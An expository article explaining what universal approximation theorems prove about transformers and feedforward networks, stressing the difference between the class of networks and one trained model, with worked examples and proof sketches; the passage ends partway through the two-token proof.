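# Are Transformers Universal Function Approximators? What Holds for the Class and What Holds for One Model

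## What it means to call transformers universal function approximators

The transformer is the neural network design behind large language models such as those in ChatGPT and Claude. In *Are Transformers universal approximators of sequence-to-sequence functions?*, Yun, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2019) proved that for any continuous function on a closed and bounded set of inputs, and any margin of error above zero, some transformer computes the function to within that margin, on average over the inputs. Mathematicians call a family of functions with this property a universal approximator.

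Universal approximation is a property of the family of transformers, not of its individual members. A particular transformer, such as a model that a company has released, computes one function. The family and the member are easy to confuse because the word "transformer" names both. Stating the claim correctly mostly requires keeping track of what may change when the function to approximate changes.

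### A network as a function

A function assigns one output to each input. *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a neural network as a big function composed of many small ones. The architecture is the pattern of composition. The smallest piece, the neuron, multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and one further number, the bias, and applies a fixed function, the activation function, to the sum. The popular activation ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. A ReLU neuron with weight 2 and bias −1 computes $\max(0, 2x-1)$, which maps 1 to 1 and 0.3 to 0. Changing the weight to 3 makes the neuron map 1 to 2, so the same architecture now computes a different function. The term "weights" usually includes the biases, so "the weights" means all the numbers that training sets.

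A transformer works on sequences. Software first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and an embedding step replaces each token by a list of $d$ numbers. A text of $n$ tokens becomes a table $X$ with $d$ rows and $n$ columns, one column per token. The table then passes through a stack of blocks, each with an attention layer and a feed-forward layer. In the version that Yun and colleagues analysed, the attention layer computes

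$$\mathrm{Attn}(X) = X + \sum_{i=1}^{h} W_O^i W_V^i X \cdot \mathrm{softmax}\big[(W_K^i X)^\top W_Q^i X\big].$$

Each $W$ is a table of weights, and $h$ is the number of attention heads, which work in parallel. For each head, $W_Q^i X$ and $W_K^i X$ give every token a query vector and a key vector, and multiplying keys by queries gives one score for every pair of tokens. Softmax turns each token's scores into positive shares that add up to 1. The token then receives an average of the vectors in $W_V^i X$, weighted by those shares. $W_O^i$ converts that average back to $d$ numbers, and the layer adds the results from all heads to $X$. The feed-forward layer then maps each column $z$ separately to $z + W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 z + b_1) + b_2$.

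Tokens therefore exchange information only in the attention layers. Yun and colleagues give the example of "I am happy" and "I am Bob". The token "I" starts as the same vector in both sentences, and its output can differ only if attention has mixed in the other tokens. Both layers also apply the same weights at every position, so shuffling the input tokens shuffles the outputs in the same way. Without information about position, "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" would produce the same output vectors in a different order. Designers solve this by adding a positional encoding, a table of numbers with one column for each position, to $X$ before the first block.

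The last step of a language model turns the final token's vector into a probability for every possible next token. Software then draws the next token at random according to those probabilities, which is why the same prompt can produce different replies. The map from the text so far to the probabilities is still a single function.

Training picks one setting of the weights, and therefore one function, however many weights there are. Engineers fix the architecture and the size (how many blocks, how many heads, how wide the layers), start with random weights, run examples through the network and compute a number, the loss, that measures how bad the outputs are. An algorithm, usually some form of gradient descent, then adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and the process repeats many times.

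### Function classes, targets and errors

A function class is the set of all functions that an architecture can compute as its weights vary and, when stated, as its size varies too. For example, the architecture $wx+b$ has two weights, and its function class is the set of all straight lines. Suppose the target function, the one to be approximated, is $x^2$ for inputs between 0 and 1. The best line is $x - \tfrac18$, whose largest error is $\tfrac18$, reached at 0, $\tfrac12$ and 1. No line therefore approximates this target to within a tolerance of 0.1.

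The target function can be much more complex than $x^2$. In her lecture notes *Universal Approximation*, Danica Sutherland (2025) writes that some neural network can approximate the function that takes any text of up to 128,000 bytes and returns the next bit of a very smart human's response. Some arguments about AI go further and treat all intelligent behaviour as the target, a step that *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) disputes.

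The theorems concern inputs from a compact domain, which for lists of numbers means a closed and bounded set, such as all numbers from 0 to 1 inclusive. Both conditions are needed. A ReLU network with one input consists of finitely many straight pieces, so on the whole number line its distance from $x^2$ grows without limit. On the numbers above 0 and up to 1, which do not form a closed set, the function $1/x$ is continuous but grows without limit near 0, and no ReLU network stays close to it there. A network within 0.01 of its target everywhere from 0 to 1 can also be far off at 5, which is outside the domain. For transformers the domain also fixes the length of the sequence, since Yun and colleagues take as inputs tables with a set number $n$ of columns. Text meets the conditions because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a length of 1,000 give a finite number of inputs. A finite set of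 points is compact, and every function on it counts as continuous.

"Within the margin" can mean two things. The uniform error between a target $f$ and an approximation $g$ on a domain $K$ is the worst gap anywhere, and the $L^p$ error is a kind of average, for a number $p$ of at least 1:

$$\|f-g\|_\infty = \sup_{x\in K}|f(x)-g(x)|, \qquad \|f-g\|_p = \Big(\int_K |f(x)-g(x)|^p\,dx\Big)^{1/p}.$$

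A function can have a small $L^1$ error and a large uniform error, as an example adapted from Sutherland's notes shows. Let the target be a step that equals 0 up to $x=0$ and 1 afterwards, and approximate it on the interval from −1 to 1 by a ramp that rises from 0 to 1 between $x=0$ and $x=\sigma$. The $L^1$ error is $\sigma/2$, so a ramp of width 0.01 has an error of 0.005, and narrower ramps make the error arbitrarily small. The uniform error is 1 for every ramp, because just to the right of zero the step is already 1 and the ramp is still close to 0. (A continuous function can reduce the uniform error to $\tfrac12$ by taking the value $\tfrac12$ at the jump, but no lower.) Yun and colleagues proved their theorem for $L^p$ error, so the approximation it guarantees can still have large errors on small regions of the domain.

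The last concept is density. A set of functions is dense in a larger set if it contains functions arbitrarily close to every function in the larger set. Sutherland compares this with the rational numbers, which are dense in the real numbers: no fraction equals $\sqrt2$, but 1.4, 1.41 and 1.414 get progressively closer. A universal approximator is a function class that is dense in the continuous functions on a compact domain, under the chosen measure of error. Many classes qualify, including polynomials, by a nineteenth-century theorem of Weierstrass. Sutherland remarks that people could just as truthfully say that decision trees can do anything.

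### The order of the quantifiers

*Learning Without Training* (2026) spells the definition out with every condition in its place: for every compact set, every continuous target on it and every tolerance, there is a size, and there is a network of that size, within the tolerance. Write $T_{N,\theta}$ for the function that a transformer of size $N$ with weights $\theta$ computes, and $C(K)$ for the continuous functions on $K$. Then the claim is

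$$\forall f\in C(K)\;\; \forall \varepsilon>0\;\; \exists N\;\; \exists\theta:\quad \|f-T_{N,\theta}\|\le\varepsilon.$$

The symbol $\forall$ means "for every" and $\exists$ means "there exists". The size and the weights come after the target and the tolerance, so they may depend on both. In *Fixed Universal Transformers*, Liu, Andoni and Hsu (2026) distinguish universal approximation, a property of families of networks, from their own construction of one transformer that imitates others through its input embedding. They write that in universal approximation, the network's size and internal weights may be specific to the target.

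Now move the network to the front:

$$\exists N\;\; \exists\theta\;\; \forall f\in C(K)\;\; \forall \varepsilon>0:\quad \|f-T_{N,\theta}\|\le\varepsilon.$$

Universal approximation means that for each continuous function and each tolerance, some network approximates the function to within that tolerance. It does not follow that one network approximates every continuous function to every tolerance. Similarly, 1.41 is within 0.01 of $\sqrt2$ and 3.14 is within 0.01 of $\pi$, but no single fraction is within 0.01 of both.

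A transformer's size can sometimes be fixed before the target is known, which is one reason universal approximation results can be confusing. In *Approximation Error Upper and Lower Bounds for Hölder Class with Transformers*, He, Jiao and colleagues (2026) consider a set of targets that satisfy the same Hölder condition, which limits how abruptly they change. They prove that, for a given tolerance, the same number of blocks is enough for every target in the set, though the weights still depend on the target.

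### One function cannot serve two targets

If the claim is reordered to say that a single fixed network can approximate every function, it is false, and the proof doesn't depend on any facts about neural networks.

Let $f$ and $g$ be two targets that differ by 2 at some input $x_0$, and let $h$ be any function whatsoever. The triangle inequality, the rule that a detour is never shorter than the direct route, gives

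$$2 = |f(x_0)-g(x_0)| \;\le\; |f(x_0)-h(x_0)| + |h(x_0)-g(x_0)|.$$

If both gaps on the right were smaller than 1, their sum would be smaller than 2, which is impossible. So $h$ misses at least one of the two targets by 1 or more.

Take $f(x)=1$ and $g(x)=-1$ for every $x$ between 0 and 1. A network that outputs 0.9 everywhere is within 0.1 of $f$ but misses $g$ by 1.9. The best compromise is to output 0 everywhere, which misses each by exactly 1. So no single network can approximate both functions to within 0.1, although a trivial network can match either one exactly. This holds for networks of any size, because the limit depends only on the distance between $f$ and $g$.

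Switching to average error does not let one fixed model approximate every target, because the triangle inequality also holds for $L^p$ error. Two continuous targets that differ at one point also differ in a region around it, so their $L^p$ distance is some $D > 0$, and every function has an error of at least $D/2$ on at least one of them. Randomness does not help either, since a model that outputs 1 or −1 with equal probability has a fixed output distribution and is wrong half the time whichever value is correct.

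A single model can give different answers for the same $x$ if the rest of its input changes. A chatbot can answer "1" when the instruction is to answer 1 and "−1" when the instruction is to answer −1. These requests are two different inputs, and the chatbot computes one function of the instruction and $x$ together. The triangle inequality rules out only two outputs for the same complete input.

### Four cases

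Whether a statement about transformers is true, and what evidence could support it, depends on what we can change after choosing the target function. The table lists the four possibilities, where $P$ is a prompt placed before the input.

| What may depend on the target | Order of the quantifiers | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Size and weights | $\forall f\;\forall\varepsilon\;\exists N\;\exists\theta$ | Yes, for standard transformers |
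| Weights only; the size is fixed | $\exists N\;\forall f\;\forall\varepsilon\;\exists\theta$ | No for the usual activations, yes for some special ones |
| Prompt only; size and weights are frozen | $\exists N\;\exists\theta\;\forall f\;\forall\varepsilon\;\exists P$ | Yes for some frozen transformers, if prompts may be arbitrary real-valued vectors |
| Nothing | $\exists N\;\exists\theta\;\forall f\;\forall\varepsilon$ | No, for any network |

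Existence proofs and upper bounds on size apply when both the size and the weights can be chosen freely. The theorem of Yun and colleagues is an example, with the width of each block held constant while the number of blocks grows. The survey *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures* (Abbasi and Hooshmand, 2025) uses "universality" in the same sense and adds that such guarantees often leave open whether optimisation finds the parameters. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likewise treats the existence of a good approximation as one of three conditions that must all hold for a trained network to be useful.

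If only the weights can change and the size is fixed, standard networks cannot approximate every target arbitrarily well, but some specially built ones can. For feedforward networks (the plain kind, without attention) of fixed size with the usual activations, the worst-case error stays above some positive floor for any weights, as Li, Shen and colleagues (2026) recall in *Optimal Tradeoffs Between Network Size and Parameter Magnitude in Neural Approximation*. For standard transformers, He and colleagues proved that the number of blocks must grow as the tolerance shrinks. Yet Li and colleagues also built a transformer of fixed size, with a single attention head, that reaches any tolerance by changing only its weights. Its feed-forward layers use an unusual activation that is an exponential curve to the left of zero and an endless zigzag to the right. In *Arbitrary-Accuracy Neural Approximation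 with Optimal Neuron Count and Optimal Bit Complexity*, Cheng, Wang and Wang (2026) reduced the number of hidden neurons needed to $d+1$ for targets with $d\ge 2$ input variables, again with a purpose-built activation, and proved that no smaller number works. Their construction packs nearly all the information about the target into the digits of one very large weight.

Fixed-size constructions are cheating in a sense, because they need weights of unlimited precision or magnitude. Yarotsky (2023) points this out in *Structure of universal formulas*, warns against confusing these constructions with the universal approximation theorem, and quantifies the limitation. If a network with $p$ weights of $B$ bits each can match arbitrary values of size up to $M$ at $k$ points, to within $\varepsilon$, then $k\log_2(M/\varepsilon)\le pB$. For example, a hundred 32-bit weights hold 3,200 bits. Matching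 values between −1 and 1 to within 0.001 takes about 10 bits per point, so such a network can fit arbitrary values at no more than about 320 points, whatever its activation function.

Some proofs concern a single transformer whose weights are frozen and whose user controls it through the prompt. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes this case from the universality of transformers "when trained". In *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, Hsu and Lai (2026) freeze a one-layer transformer at random weights and prove that, for each target in a broad set, some soft prompt (a series of real-valued vectors placed before the input) makes the network approximate that target. This does not contradict the two-target argument, because the constants 1 and −1 need different prompts and so the complete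 inputs differ. The prompt holds the information about the target that would otherwise be in the weights.

Training experiments and tests of a finished model concern a single transformer whose architecture and weights are fixed. That model computes one function, and the useful question is how closely it approximates a particular target. No theorem about the class of transformers can answer this, because the class contains both good and bad approximations of every target.

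Proofs of Turing-completeness can fall in different places among the four. They show that, for every procedure a computer can carry out, some transformer carries it out on inputs of any length. Yun and colleagues stress that neither this property nor universal approximation implies the other, since Turing-completeness deals with discrete symbols and approximation with continuous quantities. A proof is about one model if the weights, context window (the amount of text the model can take in) and numerical precision stay fixed as inputs get longer, but about a series of different models if the builder has to increase the window or precision.

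Which case fits a given chatbot also depends on what counts as its input. Suppose a company puts the same instruction before every user's message. If only the message counts as input, the instruction is something the company can vary, and results on frozen weights and varying prompts become relevant, though real instructions are text, not arbitrary vectors. If the instruction and message both count as input, the model is one fixed function. Either description is fine, but switching between them partway through an argument is a mistake. For example, a proof that some prompt exists for each task doesn't show that the model performs every task with the prompt it has.

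## Existence proofs for feedforward networks: what has to grow

Mathematicians proved universal approximation for plain feedforward networks almost thirty years before the transformer existed. In their theorems, the network is chosen after the target function and the error tolerance, so something about the network has to grow as the tolerance shrinks. In the best-known versions the number of neurons in a layer grows, in others the number of layers, and in a few strange cases only the weights.

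### One wide layer

A hidden layer is a layer of neurons between the input and the output. With one hidden layer of $N$ neurons, or units, a network whose input $x$ is a list of $d$ numbers computes

$$G(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{N}\alpha_j\,\sigma(y_j\cdot x+\theta_j),$$

where $\sigma$ is the activation function, $y_j$ and $\theta_j$ are the weights and bias of unit $j$, and $\alpha_j$ is the weight on that unit's output. Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, took any continuous $\sigma$ that tends to 0 far to the left and to 1 far to the right. He proved that for every continuous target on the cube $[0,1]^d$ and every $\varepsilon>0$, some sum of this form is within $\varepsilon$ of the target at every point. The theorem therefore concerns uniform error, and it sets no limit on the number of units or on the size of the weights.

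Also in 1989, Hornik, Stinchcombe and White's *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators* proved a similar result on any compact set for every "squashing function", meaning any non-decreasing function that runs from 0 to 1, with or without jumps. The paper also proved a weaker result for discontinuous targets. For any probability distribution over the inputs, some network differs noticeably from the target only on inputs of small total probability.

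ReLU is not a squashing function, since it grows without limit. *Multilayer Feedforward Networks With a Nonpolynomial Activation Function Can Approximate Any Function* (Leshno, Lin and colleagues, 1993) proves that a single hidden layer of unlimited width is universal if and only if its activation is not a polynomial. The result applies to activations that are piecewise continuous and bounded on every finite interval, including ReLU.

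Polynomial activations fail because adding units does not raise the degree. If $\sigma(t)=t^2$, any sum of units is a polynomial of degree at most 2 in $x$, so it misses $x^3$ by at least $\tfrac14$ somewhere between −1 and 1, however many units there are. Leshno and colleagues also showed that the biases matter. Without them, units with the activation $\sin$ compute only functions that equal 0 at $x=0$, so no sum of them can approximate $\cos x$, which equals 1 there.

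The other direction of the proof uses polynomials. If $\sigma$ is smooth and two units have weights that differ by a small amount $h$, the difference between their outputs, divided by $h$, is close to $x\,\sigma'(wx+\theta)$, which has a factor of $x$. Repeating the step gives factors of $x^2$, $x^3$ and so on, so sums of units can approximate any polynomial, and polynomials are dense by Weierstrass's theorem.

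For example, with the activation $e^t$, two units and a constant are enough for $x^2$:

$$100\,e^{0.1x}+100\,e^{-0.1x}-200\;\approx\;x^2 .$$

Between 0 and 1 the error is at most about 0.0008. Replacing 0.1 by 0.01, 100 by 10,000, and the constant by −20,000 cuts it to about 0.000008. For this target the network never needs another unit, and all the extra accuracy comes from larger weights.

### A proof that produces no network

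Cybenko's proof is by contradiction. Adding two one-layer networks, or multiplying one by a number, gives another one-layer network, so these functions behave like a plane through the origin in ordinary space. If a plane does not fill the space, some direction is perpendicular to everything in the plane. The Hahn–Banach theorem is the equivalent result for spaces of functions.

Suppose, then, that some continuous function on the cube stays a fixed distance away from every network. Hahn–Banach supplies a non-zero "perpendicular direction", and the Riesz representation theorem describes it as a way $\mu$ of spreading positive and negative weight over the cube, such that

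$$\int \sigma(y\cdot x+\theta)\,d\mu(x)=0\quad\text{for all } y \text{ and } \theta.$$

As $y$ and $\theta$ grow, the sigmoid approaches a sharp step that equals 1 on one side of a boundary and 0 on the other, so $\mu$ must put zero total weight on the side where the step equals 1, wherever the boundary lies. With one input, this means $\mu$ puts zero weight on everything to the right of any point $b$. Subtracting two of these statements gives zero weight on every interval, so $\mu$ is zero everywhere. With more inputs, Cybenko needs Fourier analysis to reach the same conclusion. But $\mu$ was assumed to be non-zero, so the function that no network approaches cannot exist.

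The proof does not construct a network, and it gives no value of $N$ or weights for any target. Cybenko wrote that his results concerned only existence, and he suspected that most problems would need "astronomical numbers of terms".

### A staircase of 1,000 units

A constructive proof is also possible, and it is short for one input. Sutherland gives a version for a target $g$ on $[0,1]$ whose slope never exceeds $M$. About $M/\varepsilon$ threshold units, each of which outputs 1 if the input is at least its threshold $b$ and 0 otherwise, suffice for a uniform error of $\varepsilon$.

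For $M=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, 1,000 units are enough, with thresholds at $0, 0.001, 0.002, \ldots, 0.999$. The first unit has output weight $g(0)$, and the unit with threshold $b_i$ has output weight $g(b_i)-g(b_{i-1})$, the change in the target since the previous threshold. An input $x$ switches on every unit with a threshold up to $x$. The weights of these units add up to the target's value at the last threshold passed, because the intermediate terms cancel. That threshold is at most 0.001 away from $x$, so the error is at most $10\times0.001=0.01$.

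For the target $10x$ and the input 0.3456, the network outputs 3.45 instead of 3.456. A tolerance of 0.001 would take 10,000 units.

A staircase needs only 500 steps, rather than 1,000, if each step takes the target's value at the middle of its stretch. No staircase does better for the target $10x$. With $N$ steps, one of them is at least $1/N$ wide, the target rises by at least $10/N$ across it, and a single value must then miss by at least $5/N$ somewhere. So for this kind of unit, the width has to grow as the allowed error shrinks. But one ReLU unit computes $10x$ exactly on this interval, so the growth depends on the activation. It also depends on how much the target changes, and Sutherland points out that no new steps are needed where the target is nearly flat.

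Smooth sigmoids can replace the threshold units if their weights are large. With a weight of 10,000, the logistic function $1/(1+e^{-t})$ outputs about 0.99995 when the input is 0.001 past the threshold. In this version, both the number of units and the size of the weights grow as the tolerance shrinks.

This proof gives the weights only if we already know the target's value at 1,000 points. Those values are easy to compute for $10x$. For a target like "translate this text", knowing that a network exists doesn't give us a way to construct or even recognise it, as Michael Nielsen remarks in LibreTexts' *Two caveats*. The number of grid points also grows very quickly with the number of inputs.

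### Narrow and deep

Instead of widening one layer, we can fix the width and add layers, but the width must reach a certain minimum. With one input, a width of one is too small. A ReLU network with a single neuron in each layer composes monotone functions, so it is itself monotone, however deep it is. It therefore cannot closely approximate the hump $4x(1-x)$, which equals 0 at 0, 1 at $\tfrac12$ and 0 at 1. A function that never falls is at least as high at 1 as at $\tfrac12$, so it misses the hump by at least $\tfrac12$ at one of those two points. A function that never rises misses by at least as much at 0 or $\tfrac12$.

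Lu and colleagues proved in 2017 that width $d+4$ is enough for ReLU networks with $d$ inputs and one output to approximate any integrable function on $\mathbb{R}^d$ arbitrarily well in $L^1$ error. Hanin and Sellke showed the same year that, for uniform approximation of continuous functions on compact sets, the minimum width for $d$ inputs and $m$ outputs is between $d+1$ and $d+m$, so it is exactly $d+1$ for a single output. With one input and one output, the minimum is 2, one more than the width of the networks that fail on the hump.

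In 2021, Park and colleagues found the exact minimum width for $L^p$ error, which is the larger of $d+1$ and $m$ for a network with $d$ inputs and $m$ outputs. They also showed that the minimum depends on the error measure. A ReLU network with one input and two outputs needs width 2 for $L^p$ error and width 3 for uniform error. In all these results, the number of layers depends on the target and the tolerance and has no upper limit, so the total number of neurons still grows.

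Residual networks seem to need fewer neurons per layer. In these networks, each layer adds its result to its input, as transformer layers do. *Deep Network Approximation* (Shen, Yang and Zhang, 2021) cites a proof by Lin and Jegelka (2018) that one ReLU neuron per hidden layer is enough. The addition carries all $d$ input numbers from layer to layer, so each neuron only has to compute a correction.

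Even polynomial activations can give universal approximation if depth can grow, as Sutherland notes. The theorem of Leshno and colleagues rules them out for a single hidden layer because the output's degree can't exceed the activation's, however wide the layer is. Adding layers raises that limit. With a squaring activation, two layers can produce $x^4$ and three can produce $x^8$.

### Why ordinary networks of fixed size fall short

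ReLU networks of fixed width and depth are not universal. With one input, the network's output is piecewise linear, and the network's size limits the number of pieces. Suppose the input line is divided into $p$ intervals, on each of which every neuron in some layer is linear. Each ReLU neuron in the next layer can add at most one kink per interval, so $W$ neurons cut each interval into at most $W+1$ parts. After $L$ hidden layers of width $W$, the output has at most $(W+1)^L$ pieces, whatever the weights are.

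For three hidden layers of ten neurons, that is $11^3=1{,}331$ pieces. The function $\sin(1333\pi x)$ has 1,333 humps on $[0,1]$, alternating between 1 and −1. Any continuous function that approximates it with error below 1 everywhere must be positive at every peak and negative at every trough, so it must change sign at least 1,332 times. Each straight piece crosses zero at most once, so the network's output changes sign at most 1,331 times. Its worst error is therefore at least 1 for every setting of the weights, which is no better than always outputting 0. A bigger network can approximate this sine, but the same argument then applies to that network with a higher-frequency sine.

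The test with fast sines comes from *Elementary superexpressive activations* (2021), which extends it to the sigmoid, tanh, Gaussian and most other activations in practical use. Networks with these activations have curved outputs, so counting straight pieces no longer works. The proof instead uses a theorem of Khovanskii that limits how many zeros such functions can have.

This does not conflict with density. Pinkus (1999), in *Approximation theory of the MLP model in neural networks*, compares the situation to polynomials, which are dense as a whole even though "polynomials of any fixed degree are rather sparse".

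### Special activations and one enormous weight

The argument about sines fails if the activation itself can have infinitely many wiggles. Maiorov and Pinkus proved that there is an activation with which two hidden layers, with $2d+1$ units in the first and $4d+3$ in the second, can uniformly approximate every continuous function on $[0,1]^d$ to any accuracy. With two inputs, the layers have 5 and 11 units. The activation is smooth, always increasing and sigmoidal, but Pinkus calls it "rather pathological" and does not recommend using it.

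Maiorov and Pinkus start from a numbered list of functions that comes arbitrarily close to every continuous function of one variable, such as the polynomials with rational coefficients. They place a suitably adjusted copy of each function on its own stretch of the activation's graph, so that a unit with bias $m$ gives function number $m$. The construction needs a second hidden layer for functions of several variables, which it reduces to functions of one variable through a theorem of Kolmogorov. With one hidden layer and two or more inputs, any fixed number of units leaves a limit on accuracy, even with a pathological activation.

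Shen and colleagues use an activation with a simple formula, a triangular wave to the right of zero and the curve $x/(1+|x|)$ to the left. For $d$ inputs, their networks have 11 hidden layers of width $36d(2d+1)$. With one input, that is 108 neurons per layer and 1,188 in all, and this fixed size is enough to approximate every continuous function on an interval to any tolerance.

The simplest construction in *Elementary superexpressive activations* makes it clearer where the information goes. Divide the domain into $N$ small cells and number them. The network has to output a prescribed value on each cell, and a fixed number of neurons can do this as follows:

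1. A rounding function turns the input into its cell number $n$.
2. A non-polynomial activation turns $n$ into a number $a_n$, with a weight chosen so that $a_1,\dots,a_N$ are rationally independent, meaning that no combination of them with fractions as coefficients gives zero, apart from the one with all coefficients zero.
3. The network multiplies $a_n$ by one further weight $s$ and keeps only the part after the decimal point.

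If the numbers $a_1,\dots,a_N$ are rationally independent, some $s$ brings the decimal parts of all $N$ products $s a_i$ as close as desired to any $N$ values between 0 and 1. For two cells with $a_1=\sqrt2$, $a_2=\sqrt3$ and target values 0.3 and 0.8, the weight $s=1.626$ gives 0.300 and 0.816, and $s=58.195$ gives 0.300 and 0.797. More accuracy, or more cells, generally requires a larger $s$ with more digits, and *Elementary superexpressive activations* calls the search for it practically unfeasible even for fairly small $N$.

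Shen and colleagues acknowledge a related problem they call the curse of memory, in which the precision their weights need grows exponentially with the number of inputs in the worst case. The number of neurons stays fixed, but the weights need more digits as the error tolerance shrinks, in line with Yarotsky's count of bits.

The weights in all these constructions depend on the target. If the two values in the example change to 0.6 and 0.1, $s$ has to change.

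### Inputs outside the domain

The classical theorems allow the error outside the compact set to grow exponentially or faster with the size of the input, as van Nuland (2024) notes in *Noncompact uniform universal approximation*. He calls it a common misconception that neural networks can uniformly approximate every continuous function on the whole space, and gives $\sin x$ and $e^x$ as counterexamples for all activations not specially tailored to them.

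A ReLU network has a finite number of straight pieces, so it cannot follow $\sin x$ on the whole number line, just as it cannot follow $x^2$. Past the last kink, its graph is a straight line. A level line is at least 1 away from the sine at some point in every cycle, and the distance from a sloping line grows without limit. Making the network larger moves the last kink further out but does not remove it. Sigmoid networks also fail, because each unit flattens out far from zero.

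Hornik and colleagues concluded from their theorem that any failure in applications must come from inadequate learning, too few hidden units, or a target that is not a deterministic function of the input. Inputs that differ from those the approximation was meant for seem to be another possible cause.

Van Nuland proved that networks with one hidden layer can uniformly approximate, over the whole input space, every continuous function that fades to zero far from the origin. This holds for any continuous, non-polynomial activation that approaches a straight line on each side, as ReLU does. He also found that depth matters more on the whole space than on a compact domain, where one layer is always enough in principle. For sigmoid-like activations with two or more inputs, some two-layer networks cannot be uniformly approximated by one-layer networks of any width. One example is a smoothed logical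 AND, which is close to 1 only when both inputs are large.

### Polynomials are dense too

Older approximation methods share the density property of neural networks. Cybenko wrote that his sums merely generalise approximation by finite Fourier series, which are sums of sines and cosines. Leshno and colleagues prove their theorem using the density of polynomials. Any argument that relies only on universal approximation therefore applies equally to polynomials, and few people would accept such an argument as evidence that a polynomial of very high degree could hold a conversation.

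As approximators, polynomials and ReLU networks differ only in the size they need to reach a given accuracy, and which needs to be larger depends on the target function. Two ReLU units compute the absolute value $|x|$ exactly, as $\max(0,x)+\max(0,-x)$. Because $|x|$ has a corner at zero, the best polynomial of degree $n$ on $[-1,1]$ has an error of about $0.28/n$, so an error of 0.001 takes a degree of about 280. A polynomial of degree 2 represents $x^2$ exactly, but on $[0,1]$ a chain of $P$ straight pieces has an error of at least $1/(8P^2)$, so a ReLU network needs at least 12 pieces to get within 0.001.

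Pinkus notes that a method without density cannot approximate a large class of functions, and he says this is why networks with no hidden layer were abandoned. He adds that density does not guarantee that a method approximates efficiently.

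## Existence proofs for transformers

The theorems about feedforward networks do not automatically cover transformers. Given $n$ tokens of $d$ numbers each, a feedforward network takes all $dn$ numbers as a single input and has separate weights for each. A transformer applies the same weights to every token and mixes tokens only through attention. In 2019 Yun and colleagues proved that transformers are universal approximators despite these restrictions, and later authors showed that this remains true with more and more of the architecture removed. However, transformers with relative positional encoding, a common design choice, are not universal approximators if we measure the worst-case error.

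### Why the earlier proofs do not apply

With enough feed-forward layers, a transformer can approximate any continuous function of a single token. But feed-forward layers alone cannot compute $x_1+x_2$ at the first position, however many there are, because they process each token separately.

Attention lets a token's output depend on the other tokens, but each attention score depends on only two tokens, and a head computes all its scores with the same weight matrices. A target function can depend on all the tokens jointly, as the product of ten tokens does. Yun and colleagues also note that the earlier proof for residual networks with one neuron per layer does not extend to transformers, because transformers share weights heavily.

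The last restriction is permutation equivariance. Without positional encodings, shuffling a transformer's input tokens only shuffles its outputs in the same way. If the columns of $X$ are the tokens, a transformer $g$ satisfies $g(XP)=g(X)P$ for every permutation matrix $P$.

This rules out many simple targets. Suppose the target returns the first token at every position, so that $(0,1)$ should give $(0,0)$ and $(1,0)$ should give $(1,1)$. If the transformer returns $(u,v)$ for $(0,1)$, it must return $(v,u)$ for $(1,0)$. Then $u$ would have to be close to both 0 and 1, so the error is at least $\tfrac12$ on one of the two inputs, whatever the transformer's size or weights.

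### The theorems of 2019

The set $\mathcal T^{h,m,r}$ consists of the functions computed by stacks of any number of transformer blocks, each with $h$ attention heads of size $m$ and a feed-forward layer with $r$ hidden units. The head size is the number of entries in each query, key and value vector, so in a head of size 1 each of these vectors is a single number.

The first theorem concerns continuous, permutation-equivariant targets that are zero outside some compact set. For every such target, every finite $p\ge1$ and every $\varepsilon>0$, some transformer in $\mathcal T^{2,1,4}$ has an $L^p$ error of at most $\varepsilon$. The second theorem does not require equivariance. For every continuous target on a compact domain, some transformer $g$ in $\mathcal T^{2,1,4}$ and some positional encoding $E$ give $g(X+E)$ an $L^p$ error of at most $\varepsilon$. The encoding $E$ is trainable, so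 we may choose it, like the weights, to achieve this error.

Two heads of size 1 and four hidden units per block are enough for every target, tolerance, sequence length $n$ and embedding size $d$. Transformers with more heads or wider layers can compute everything these can, so they are universal too. The number of blocks and the size of the weights may grow without limit.

The theorems fix the sequence length $n$ in advance, so approximating similar functions on sequences of 1,000 and 2,000 tokens may require different networks.

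Yun and colleagues also simplified the architecture by leaving out layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers between layers in real transformers, and by letting every token attend to the whole sequence. In most language models, a token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so these models can only approximate functions whose output at each position does not depend on later tokens.

### The main idea: a different number for each context

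A feed-forward layer can use a token's context only if attention has already put that context into the token's column. Yun and colleagues therefore define a contextual mapping, which takes a finite set of sequences and gives every token in every sequence a number that no other token in the same sequence or any other sequence has. Without positional encodings, reorderings of a sequence count as the same sequence. For example, the word "I" gets one number in "I am happy" and another in "I am Bob".

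Averaging the tokens is not enough to distinguish every sequence. The sequences $[0.5, 0, 1]$ and $[0.5, 0.25, 0.75]$ both average 0.5, so a token of value 0.5 would get the same summary in both. Changing one token always changes the average, but changes to two tokens can cancel out.

The proof rounds the inputs to a finite grid, computes a contextual mapping on the grid that gives every token in every context its own number, and looks up the output for each number. Skip connections let a transformer do these steps one after another. With them, a layer whose weights are set to zero passes its input on unchanged, so a stack of blocks can act as a run of feed-forward layers, then a run of attention layers, then feed-forward layers again.

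### The proof with two tokens

If an input has two tokens, each a single number between 0 and 1, the possible inputs form a square. A grid with step $\delta=0.25$ cuts this square into 16 cells. As in the staircase construction for feedforward networks, a function that is constant on each cell can closely approximate a continuous target if the cells are small enough.

Feed-forward layers first round every number down to the nearest grid point. One layer handles the numbers from 0.25 up to 0.5 by subtracting the excess over 0.25, and leaves all other numbers unchanged. Other layers do the same for the other intervals. The input $[0.31, 0.92]$ becomes $[0.25, 0.75]$, as does every other input in the same grid cell.

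Attention then computes the contextual mapping. The construction first uses hardmax in place of softmax, which puts all the weight on the token with the highest score. The key of token $k$ is its value $z_k$ and the query of token $j$ is $z_j-b$, for some threshold $b$, so the score is $z_k(z_j-b)$. This score is highest for the largest $z_k$ when $z_j > b$ and for the smallest when $z_j < b$, so the head returns the maximum of the sequence to tokens above $b$ and the minimum to tokens below $b$.

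Now take two heads with thresholds $b<b'$ and subtract the second's output from the first's. A token between the thresholds receives the maximum minus the minimum. Any other token receives zero, because both heads return the same number for it. Yun and colleagues call this a selective shift, and it is why the theorem needs two heads.

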